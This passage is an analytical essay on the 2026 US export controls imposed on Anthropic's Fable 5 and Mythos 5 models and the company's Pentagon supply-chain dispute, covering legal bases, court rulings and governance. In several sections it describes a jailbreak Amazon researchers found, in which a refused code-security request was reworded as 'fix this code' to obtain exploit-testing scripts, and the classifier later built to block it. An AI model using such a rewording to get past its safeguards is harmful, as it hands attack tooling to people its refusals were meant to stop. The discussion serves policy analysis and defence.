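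That last claim is very hard to reconcile with Anthropic's tests. If a small, older model can reproduce the most alarming result in Amazon's report, the report is not evidence that anyone reached the abilities that set Mythos apart. Either the officials had other evidence, perhaps from the other companies or the NSA, or they read too much into Amazon's report.

The public outside evidence mostly supports Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. She thought the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders ask every day. Anthropic had given her the report, so she was not an entirely independent choice. Bracy reports in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that about 80 security executives and experts then signed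 an open letter describing the models as good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". The letter is weaker evidence about this particular bypass because it concerns what the models can do in general.

The case for the officials rests partly on what was known on 12 June, when nobody had yet spent two weeks testing the flaw. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model, and one way around the safeguards had worked. An official might reasonably have wanted a pause until someone knew how far the bypass went. White House officials had also heard Amodei compare the dangers of his technology to those of a nuclear bomb, and they were baffled that he would not take the model down over a known weakness.

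Anthropic replied that every safeguard in the industry has narrow jailbreaks, so recalling models over them would "essentially halt all new model deployments". This is a good argument against making such recalls a general rule, but a weaker one against a request to take the models offline for a few days. Still, it is hard to agree to a pause when nobody will explain the reason for it.

Sacks's claim that Amodei refused to fix the flaw is probably wrong, or at least too strong. Amodei did decline to take the model down at once, but in Politico's account, which relies heavily on administration sources, he also asked for more information. Sources close to Anthropic deny that the company ever refused to fix anything, and it had a fix ready by the end of the month.

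Officials also gave reasons that had little to do with the jailbreak. One said in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. Anthropic could not have shortened that wait by patching the model. Other officials complained that the company had failed to honour the executive order of 2 June. According to Fox Business, the government had told Anthropic this launch would be the order's first test case, but the procedures the company was supposed to follow were not due until August.

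### The letter and its legal basis

The Commerce Department did not publish the letter, so lawyers had to guess at its legal basis until Bloomberg published a copy on 16 June. They agreed that the main statute was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which governs exports of civilian products that also have military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the department's export control office, applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations.

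The bureau ordinarily adds a new product to its controls by proposing a rule and taking public comments. An is-informed letter instead lets it bind one company immediately and in private. The bureau has often used such letters to tell American makers of chips and chipmaking equipment that they need a licence to sell to particular buyers in China.

An early analysis, Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), described the power to send these letters over activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The letter turned out to rest on two other provisions, which Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls* (2026) sets out:

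- Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets the bureau require a licence where there is an "unacceptable risk" that a product will end up in use by, or for, a foreign country's military intelligence.
- A section of the act, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), lets it set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

Lutnick made the finding that the regulation requires but gave no facts to support it, which explains why news reports seemed to disagree about whether he gave a reason. Reuters reported that he warned of an unacceptable risk of the models reaching military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, in a story iTnews carried as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable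 an Export?* notes that he also did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible. Anthropic's complaint that the letter contained no specifics is therefore accurate.

The department had sent letters like this before, but never one this broad. Earlier letters dealt with particular buyers, mostly in China. This one covered every foreign person in every country, for a product that had been free of export controls the day before. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in a fixed list of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela, yet Lutnick used it to cut off Canadians and British government testers. The department could point to the real risk that someone in a friendly country might pass access on to an unfriendly one, but the same reasoning could justify a worldwide ban on almost any product.

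On 18 June, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked for the evidence behind the finding and whether other public models had the same abilities. They also asked whether the department had given public notice and consulted other agencies, as § 4817(b)(2) requires before it can treat something as an emerging technology.

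Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, answered some of this at a hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). He said that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that such assessments were the job of CAISI, the department's AI testing centre. Other agencies had not reviewed the decision, and in his view the law did not require them to. Kessler was comparing is-informed letters with licence applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments normally review, so his answer leaves open whether the Commerce Department could skip the separate process for emerging technologies.

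Kessler also said that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they don't follow the path set out in the June executive order. Because a senior official was linking the export power to the supposedly voluntary review, this statement is better evidence for critics who call the review compulsory than the order against Anthropic alone.

### Is remote use of a model an export?

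Export law developed around physical objects that cross borders, such as machine parts, blueprints and disks. When a lawyer in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question, the model stays on a server and only text comes back. Lutnick's authority to act as he did depends largely on what, if anything, Anthropic exports in that exchange. Rozenshtein distinguishes three possible answers.

| What counts as the export | Whom a control would reach | Fit with existing rules |
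|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign staff who work with them, and anyone abroad who gets a copy | Good |
| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who get help with something already controlled, such as attack software | Arguable |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | Doubtful |

The letter depends on the broadest answer, because it shut out people who only ask the model questions and have no access to its weights. For users inside the United States, the department has to rely on the deemed export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national on American soil as an export to that person's home country. The dispute is over what counts as a "release" under that rule.

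According to Harvard Law Review, the bureau's past statements make it a stretch to call ordinary use of a model a "release". In 2016 the bureau explained that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and neither is being able to access it. It has also treated cloud computing, in which customers run programs on someone else's machines, as a service outside the regulations. A Fable 5 user is in much the same position as a cloud customer, since they never see the model's weights, design or source code.

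The department's best reply would probably be to point to distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. If a Chinese laboratory can copy much of what Fable 5 can do this way, access to the model starts to look like a slow transfer of the technology. Anthropic would struggle to dismiss the danger, because it has often warned that Chinese laboratories distill its models.

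The deemed export rule covers source code, which people can read, but not object code, the converted form that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can, with difficulty, work backwards from object code to something like the source. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a chat window one. The comparison is imperfect because distillation may be much more practical than reverse engineering, but it helps Anthropic more than the government.

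Treating the answers as the export avoids the problem of release, since the user clearly receives them. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so detailed instructions for building an attack tool might qualify, while a cooking recipe would not. In the letter, Lutnick restricted the models themselves. He did not distinguish between kinds of answers or identify any controlled item that the models would help to make. The department would have to argue that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which depends on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

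Congress's actions also count against the department. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. The House would have had little need for the bill if existing law already covered such use, though legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt. The Biden administration had briefly put model weights on the control list. That rule would at least have given officials a settled category to work from, but the Trump administration rescinded it in 2025.

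Rozenshtein called the order's legal authority plausible on 15 June, before the text was public. A later essay in Harvard Law Review, written with access to the letter, called that authority "novel and uncertain". The essay's judgment seems more accurate for ordinary users, though a control limited to the model weights would have a much stronger legal basis.

Legion LegalTech sued on 23 June, asking a federal judge in Washington to strike down the order and calling the harm to its business "existential". The case might have settled the question, but Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, which left no ban for the judge to strike down. Anthropic had the strongest grounds for a challenge, but it chose to negotiate and was not a party to the case.

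### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met with officials almost daily after the shutdown. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, the company's chief compute officer, and let Mythos 5 return for more than 100 American companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could also use it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

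Mythos 5 came back first, even though it had fewer safeguards, because the government could check a list of its 100 known customers. It could not do this for Fable 5, a consumer product with users all over the world, so that model had to wait until officials were satisfied with its safeguards.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. He said little publicly about what had changed. His statement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, cited the bureau's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models and close work with Anthropic over the previous two weeks. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) summarises the three commitments by Anthropic that Lutnick listed in the withdrawal letter: to look for and address security risks, to work with the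 government on standards for releasing current and future models, and to report malicious activity.

According to its notice, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the Commerce Department's own testers thought highly of safeguards that its secretary had treated as inadequate. The two positions don't quite contradict each other, because strong safeguards can still have a weakness.

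Besides the patch, Anthropic promised designated agencies expanded early access to major new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for government research. It also promised to share its reports about attackers with the government before publishing them. Some of this continued existing work, but the company described other parts as new proposals.

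Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so that companies and officials could at least argue in the same terms next time. It would score each jailbreak on four things:

1. how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do
2. how many different kinds of attack it helps with
3. how little work it takes to turn it into a real attack
4. how easily other people could find it.

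Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first and probably low on the second. It might score higher on the third, since the researchers seem to have needed only ordinary questions. In June, a scale like this would have shown the two sides where they disagreed, but it would not have ended the argument, because they disputed the facts behind the first score.

Part of the restriction continued by agreement after the licence requirement ended. Mythos 5 stayed confined to approved American organisations, according to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, and Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on when its other partners, including foreign ones, could have it.

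Lutnick seemed content with the arrangement by September, when he said of Anthropic, "They've done what we asked" (Axios, *Lutnick*, 2026). The withdrawal letter still lets the department reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter contains no criteria for that decision and does not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal.

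## What a company loses when a restriction comes without reasons

In a statement on the night it took Fable 5 offline, Anthropic objected to the government's order but repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models. It wanted that power to be part of "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear ...", and said the order fell short of that. Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, wrote "One reaps what one sows" and blamed Amodei's fear-mongering, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

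A company can support the government's power to restrict a model and still object to a restriction that comes without reasons. Similarly, someone can want the police to have the power of arrest and still object when officers refuse to name the charge. But being consistent does little to show that a company's objection is principled, because a company that loses can nearly always find some condition that the government failed to meet.

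Having stated its conditions in advance helps Anthropic. Two days before the order, Amodei had asked for protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. In April, in a separate dispute with the Pentagon described in Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the company's lawyers had demanded notice and a chance to respond. Its behaviour after it got its way is less reassuring. Axios noted that Lutnick's letter of 26 June, which allowed Mythos 5 to return, mentioned new "protocols and standards" without elaborating. Anthropic called the outcome a "constructive resolution" and did not complain this time that the reasons were thin, though it still asked for a transparent process and rules that apply equally to every developer.

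The June statement also mixed two objections. Anthropic disagreed with the result, claiming that a narrow jailbreak doesn't justify a recall. That objection would fail if the NSA had solid evidence of danger. Anthropic also complained that nobody had explained the concern, and this objection would still be valid, because a company whose model has a dangerous fault has the most need to know what it is. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) suggests that the company was protecting its reputation for safety before selling shares. That may well be true, but it doesn't make the second objection wrong.

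Lutnick did give a legal conclusion, that the models might reach foreign military intelligence. If officials supported such a conclusion with facts, the company could fix the fault or dispute the evidence, other developers could predict how officials would treat them, and the public could judge the officials.

### Fixing the fault

Officials told Anthropic by phone that they were worried about a jailbreak, but other explanations soon circulated. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* pointed to China. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved for access to Mythos. Officials suspected one of the new ones, a South Korean telecom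 company, of ties to China.

Each explanation called for a different response.

| If the concern was | Anthropic could |
|---|---|
| the bypass that Amazon found | retrain its classifiers |
| that any bypass might exist | do nothing that would satisfy the government |
| a Mythos customer with suspected ties to China | cut off that customer |
| government systems that weren't yet secure | only wait |

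The second row was a real possibility. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, which many security experts think no developer can build. Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. The controls lasted 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

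The missing reasons probably account for only some of those days. Amazon had promptly told Anthropic about the bypass, so the company could start on a patch without Lutnick's help, and training and testing a new classifier takes time anyway. But Anthropic couldn't tell whether a patch would be enough.

Anthropic also couldn't ask whether the patch was worth its drawbacks. Katie Moussouris, the outside expert who had read Amazon's report, argued in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. Anthropic's new classifier did fix the behaviour, contrary to her expectation, but it also interferes with ordinary coding, which bears out her warning about making the model worse. If officials had explained their concern, they could have discussed this trade-off with Anthropic before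 it added the classifier.

### Disputing the facts

Moussouris gives the fullest public account of what Amazon's researchers did. The researchers collected open-source code with publicly known flaws and wrote new code with deliberate flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Claude Opus to review the code for security issues, and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to "fix this code" and used several manual steps to turn the output into scripts for testing the repairs.

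David Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", as Rozenshtein quotes him. Someone with the report behind the order could dispute whether a script that tests a repair is a cyber weapon. Anthropic had a report that it believed was the basis for the order, but if the officials were relying on something else, the company was rebutting the wrong document.

The most important test was simply to give weaker models the same task and see whether they could do it too. Invented numbers can illustrate how much officials could have learned from it. Suppose they thought there was a 30% chance that the bypass gave access to Mythos's most dangerous abilities. Suppose also that weaker models would match the result 5% of the time if it did and 90% of the time if it didn't.

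- If the weaker models succeed, the chance of serious danger falls to about 2% (0.015 out of 0.645).
- If they fail, it rises to about 80% (0.285 out of 0.355).

Either result of the test on weaker models should have changed what a reasonable official did next. Anthropic had run a version of the test by 12 June and a thorough one by the end of the month, but the government had taken no formal step to invite the results. Giving the company a chance to respond would have helped the officials at least as much as the company. It would have helped them less if their real evidence concerned Chinese access, which no test on weaker models could settle.

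### Warning other developers

The law firm Mayer Brown's client note *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) warned that the action against one company had created uncertainty for the whole AI and cloud industry. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) found the same worry among developers and their customers.

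A rival could have interpreted the order in several ways. Perhaps any jailbreak was enough for a recall, in which case the rival should delay its own launch. Perhaps only models as good at hacking as Mythos were at risk, or only companies that refused to take a model down when officials called. CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, pointed out that the US and British governments had both examined Fable 5, so a review before launch didn't seem to offer much protection. In questions published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, the four House members who wrote to Lutnick on 18 June asked what developers could rely on to judge whether their own models were next, what it would take to lift the order, and who would decide.

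Security research may suffer too. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy had told Bessent he was concerned about the hacking abilities of every leading model. The government then shut down the one model his researchers had reported on, and an Amazon engineer said colleagues were joking that the company had "snitched". A company that finds a flaw in a partner's model may hesitate to tell officials if it can't predict what they will do.

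### Would the same standard halt every release?

Anthropic made its own prediction, that new releases would stop if the government applied the same standard to everyone. The argument runs like this:

1. Every frontier model has at least one narrow jailbreak.
2. Someone will find it and tell the government.
3. A narrow jailbreak is enough for a recall.
4. The government would therefore recall every new frontier model, and developers would stop releasing them.

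The first step is well supported, and the second, which Anthropic left unstated, is plausible for any popular model. The third is weak because the letter contained no rule, so Anthropic was guessing at the government's rule.

A defender of the order could reply that the standard for safeguards should depend on what they are meant to prevent, since a small gap matters more when the potential harm is greater. Anthropic can hardly deny that Mythos 5 is unusual, because it says the model finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. If the rule applied only to models with such abilities, a narrow jailbreak could take Fable 5 off the market without halting the release of weaker models.

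This is a good reply for the first few days, when nobody knew how far the bypass went, but it gets weaker once testers have examined it. According to Anthropic's evidence, the bypass gave users nothing they couldn't already get from much smaller models, so the strength of the model behind the safeguards made no difference to what leaked. The reply will also weaken as rivals catch up with Mythos, because the stricter rule will then cover their models too and Anthropic's prediction will start to come true.

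Limiting recalls to universal jailbreaks wouldn't be enough either, because Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually find one for its models. A workable rule would have to take into account how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do and how quickly the developer can fix it. In a later description of its safeguards, Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories, from clearly dangerous to clearly benign, and says it doesn't intend to block them all. Officials could have used similar categories to say which kinds of requests would justify a recall if they got past the safeguards.

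### How outsiders judged the order

People outside the dispute had very little evidence to judge it by. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* observed that almost everything on the public record was secondhand, and much of it came from parties with something at stake. *When Intelligence Becomes a Controlled Capability*, published by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, called it "almost impossible to know from the outside" who was right. Even in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export control office, would neither confirm nor deny to Congress that Jassy had raised concerns, according to S&P Global.

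Most of the public criticism was about how the government had acted, and it came from people who disagree about nearly everything else in AI policy. The libertarian Cato Institute judged the order by long-standing rule-of-law principles. These hold that people should know the rules that govern them early enough to comply, that officials should act only where they have clear authority, and that they should treat like cases alike. The institute found that the order failed to meet any of these principles and noted that the public had learned of it from Anthropic, not from the government. It wants Congress to write a proper framework.

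The EFF, a digital rights group that fought export controls on encryption software in the 1990s, treated the order as a threat to free speech. Courts in the encryption cases recognised that computer code can be protected expression, and the group applies the same reasoning to restrictions on AI models. It thought Anthropic's warnings had fed public anxiety, but accepted that real cyber risks might justify limited rules. It objected that these rules were neither "rational and evenhanded" nor based on any danger unique to Mythos. The second objection goes too far, given the evidence that Mythos Preview was well ahead at developing exploits.

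The free-market R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* warned that if officials use export controls against one company without published criteria, other companies will take the controls less seriously and look for ways around them. A supporter of binding AI oversight, writing in Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, called export control the administration's "least answerable instrument".

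More than 100 security executives and experts signed the open letter to Lutnick and Cairncross, up from about 80 in early reports. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, led the effort, according to SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. The signers included people at Nvidia and Adobe, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. They wanted the controls lifted because defenders were losing a tool while attackers had others nearly as good. Moussouris signed, but she acknowledged that her colleagues hadn't read Amazon's report. The letter is therefore poor evidence that the officials had misread the bypass, though it is good evidence of what defenders lost in the outage.

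Some outsiders were more willing to believe the government. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless set out the case that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is the kind of civilian product with military uses they exist for. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, thought the order might reflect a legitimate security concern or a disproportionate reaction. He was more confident that it was not a deliberate attempt to show Europe that Washington could switch off its technology. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, had already warned that a nation that depends on others for technology is one "that can be unplugged overnight".

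So the objection to the lack of reasons had a basis beyond Anthropic's dislike of losing. But most of these people wrote within days of the order, when the technical details came largely from Anthropic and its allies, so they could judge the procedure much better than the danger.

### The case for saying nothing

Officials have serious arguments for withholding their reasons. Explaining a jailbreak can teach others how to use it. Amazon's central trick fits into three words, so it was almost impossible to describe without giving it away, and attackers could have tried the same words on other companies' models. An official who waits for a patch before explaining anything is doing what security researchers often do with a newly discovered flaw.

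Intelligence is harder still to share. Suppose the NSA has intercepted messages showing that a foreign military unit uses Fable 5 through a particular customer. If officials name the customer, the unit may work out how they know, and the NSA would lose its source. Telling only the company is also risky, because an employee might talk or the company might tip off the unit when it closes the account. Even a vague summary could reveal too much if the unit saw it, since the unit would know what to look for.

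If officials had to explain a restriction before imposing it, they would sometimes act too late. Several agencies may have to approve every sentence of the explanation, which could take days, while an attack on a bank or a power grid might take hours. A company that knows exactly which prompt alarmed the government may also block that prompt, announce a fix and leave the underlying weakness alone.

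These arguments are strong against publishing everything immediately, weaker against telling the company in confidence, and weaker still against explaining later. They also fit the events of June poorly. Sacks, one of the president's advisers, described the jailbreak on X the day after the order, and Anthropic had already published the gist of the technique, so officials could hardly have needed to keep those details out of a private letter. If there was secret intelligence about Chinese access, the case for withholding that is much stronger.

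### Saying part of it

Governments can often give some of their reasons without giving all of them. An unclassified summary in June might have read: "Testers got Fable 5 to find flaws in code after it had refused a direct request, and to write an exploit for one of them. We will lift this order when our testers can no longer do so." Anthropic would have learned what to fix, and its rivals roughly what to avoid, without the government revealing any prompts. But officials could make such summaries too vague to be useful, as in "an unacceptable risk of diversion."

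Officials could explain the secret part of their reasons to a few company employees who hold security clearances. Those employees could then challenge the evidence, but they couldn't share it with the engineers who have to make the repair, many of whom may be foreign nationals. A briefing would therefore help the company more with disputing the facts than with fixing the fault, and it wouldn't help other developers. Congress can stand in for the public to some extent, and the four House members offered to hear Lutnick's answers in a classified session.

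In an emergency, officials could act first and be required to give written reasons by a fixed deadline. That almost completely addresses the argument about speed, as long as the deadline is short and officials can't extend it at will. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows why a deadline is useful. The company received notice on 4 March that the department considered it a supply-chain risk, but it didn't receive the formal determination, dated 3 March, until 19 March.

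### What *Ralls* would require

American courts have considered how much the government must tell a company when it cites national security. The leading case involves the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign purchases of American businesses. Ralls, an American corporation with two Chinese owners, bought four companies that were planning wind farms in Oregon, near a US Navy site. It didn't ask for approval first. CFIUS halted construction, and President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell the companies.

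Ralls argued that it had never seen the evidence. In July 2014 a federal appeals court in Washington agreed that the government had violated the Constitution's guarantee of due process, which requires fair procedure before the state takes someone's property. The reasoning in the D.C. Circuit's *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Inv. in U.S* (2014) went roughly as follows:

1. Congress had barred courts from reviewing the president's decision to block a purchase, but not from reviewing whether the procedure was constitutional.
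2. Ralls fully owned the companies under state law once the purchase closed. It didn't forfeit that protection by failing to ask for approval first.
3. The government therefore had to tell Ralls what it was planning, show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond before the president decided.

The ruling changed a lot, because the government had typically shared nothing before then, as Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Decision in Ralls Corp v CFIUS May Provide a Peek* explains. But Ralls had no right to classified evidence, and the president could still order the same sale again after hearing its reply. The court also did not decide whether the government could withhold unclassified material under executive privilege, which protects some internal deliberations, according to JD Supra's *Ralls Case*.

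Part of the *Ralls* ruling fits the June order well. Amazon's report was a private company's research, and nothing public suggests it was classified when Amazon wrote it, so it is the sort of evidence the court thought Ralls should have seen. Anthropic's lawyers already rely on *Ralls* in the Pentagon case.

The comparison is weaker on property. Ralls had to give up companies it owned, while Anthropic kept its model and lost permission to offer it to foreigners. The Commerce Department would say that nobody owns a right to export. Anthropic could answer that the order also made it lose its American customers and disrupted contracts it had already signed, but the department would reply that Anthropic chose to cut those customers off. A court might accept either argument.

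The other difficulty is time, because someone could misuse a model on the day of the order, whereas a wind farm stays in place while lawyers exchange documents. Courts generally let officials act before a hearing when waiting would be dangerous, so *Ralls* might have entitled Anthropic to see the evidence soon after the order but not before it. And if the decisive evidence came from the NSA's secret sources, the ruling would have given Anthropic little beyond the Amazon report, which it apparently already had.

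## Equal treatment and political pressure

A company benefits from seeing the evidence only if the evidence is the real reason for the decision. The officials who restrict a model may also be buying from its developer, arguing with it in public or fighting it in court. When Lutnick restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, the government was doing all three with Anthropic.

A government's power over releases is hard to keep separate from its other dealings with a developer because it is useful for bargaining in them. Suppose a department wants a developer to drop a clause from a supply contract. If the developer can lose only the contract, it can work out whether the clause is worth that much. If the same government can also delay its next model, the developer might lose far more by refusing, and it has to consider this even if no official mentions it. This power also creates a problem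 for fair-minded officials, because after a public quarrel even a justified restriction looks like revenge, and the company has an incentive to describe it that way.

### The dispute with the Department of War

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its ordinary ones, allowing foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking but ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the department signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest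 public account of what went wrong.

The two limits were only promises in a contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude, and it could not alter or switch off a model once it was running on the Pentagon's systems.

In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not anticipate when they wrote existing laws. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

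The Pentagon was reasonably worried about depending on a supplier with its own views on how to fight. Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating the contract, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to its limits. Nobody would want to make that call during an attack. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave this uncertainty too little weight.

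On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 pm on the 27th to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage government systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without the limits. The two threats are inconsistent, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

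Amodei refused publicly on the 26th. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and ordered the designation. He also barred every military contractor from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Lin explained in the preliminary injunction ruling that, under that ban, a company that used Claude to run a customer service chatbot could not have been a defence contractor.

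The formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they stayed in force, would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least ten times the maximum value of the disputed contract. A company can afford to lose a customer over a principle much more easily than it can afford a loss of that size.

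### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth had relied on two laws that send challenges to different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026) had compared the laws a week earlier. Rozenshtein later filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

| | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 |
|---|---|---|
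| Notice to the company | 30 days | None |
| Right to respond | Yes | No |
| Contracts it can affect | Potentially all federal contracts | Defense Department contracts |
| Review in court | D.C. Circuit | Barred if the government limits disclosure of its decision |
| Outcome for Anthropic | Lost, 2–1, in September | Won in August |

Congress wrote § 3252 mainly to guard against foreign saboteurs, who generally have no constitutional right to a hearing. The law requires checks inside the government instead of notice. The secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that nothing less drastic would work, and tell Congress which alternatives he considered. Hegseth told Congress that nothing less drastic was available but did not discuss any alternatives. According to Endrias and Rozenshtein, the only publicly known earlier use of either law was against Acronis, a Swiss security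 firm with reported Russian ties.

On 26 March, Lin issued a preliminary injunction that suspended the government-wide ban, the contractor ban and the § 3252 designation while the case continued. She left the Pentagon free to switch to another supplier by lawful means. The government appealed, and both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled in the other case.

The D.C. Circuit was less sympathetic, and on 8 April it refused to suspend the § 4713 designation. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in how the military obtains AI during a war. The United States was then fighting Iran. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche called the decision "a resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News'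 *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*.

Lin gave her final judgment on 27 August and found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Her reasoning had four steps:

1. Anthropic had spoken publicly on a matter of public concern, the limits on military use of AI.
2. The punishment was severe enough to discourage an ordinary person from speaking.
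3. The speech was a substantial motive. Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's ideology and rhetoric, and Michael's risk memo complained of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".
4. The government had not shown that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the terms in private. The limits had been in place for two years, and nobody had recorded a supply-chain concern until the quarrel became public.

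The finding on motive is strong because much of the evidence came from the officials themselves. The fourth step is more open to argument, because Amodei refused the contract terms in that same public statement. The timing would look much the same if officials had been angry about the refusal and indifferent to the publicity.

Lin also held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond, relying partly on *Ralls*. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. If given that chance, the company could have told him that it had no way to do so. In court, the government stopped defending that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future model, though the Pentagon tests each new model before using it.

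Anthropic lost some of its claims in California. Lin rejected its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers and dismissed claims against several agencies that had done little or nothing to carry out the ban.

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the § 4713 designation. It found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a risk covered by the law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority thought the law applied to "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA is a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the law for deceptive, hostile suppliers. She warned that under the majority's reading,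 any contractor that enforces limits the Pentagon finds unreasonable becomes a security risk.

The rulings rest partly on different statutory wording, so both courts could be right about their own statute. Section 3252 concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or "subvert" a system, while § 4713 also covers acts that "manipulate" one, which the majority read as simply controlling it. The rulings are harder to reconcile on the Constitution, because the D.C. Circuit also found that Hegseth had not crossed any constitutional limit. But Lin was also judging the government-wide ban and the contractor ban, which made it easier to see the whole episode as punishment.

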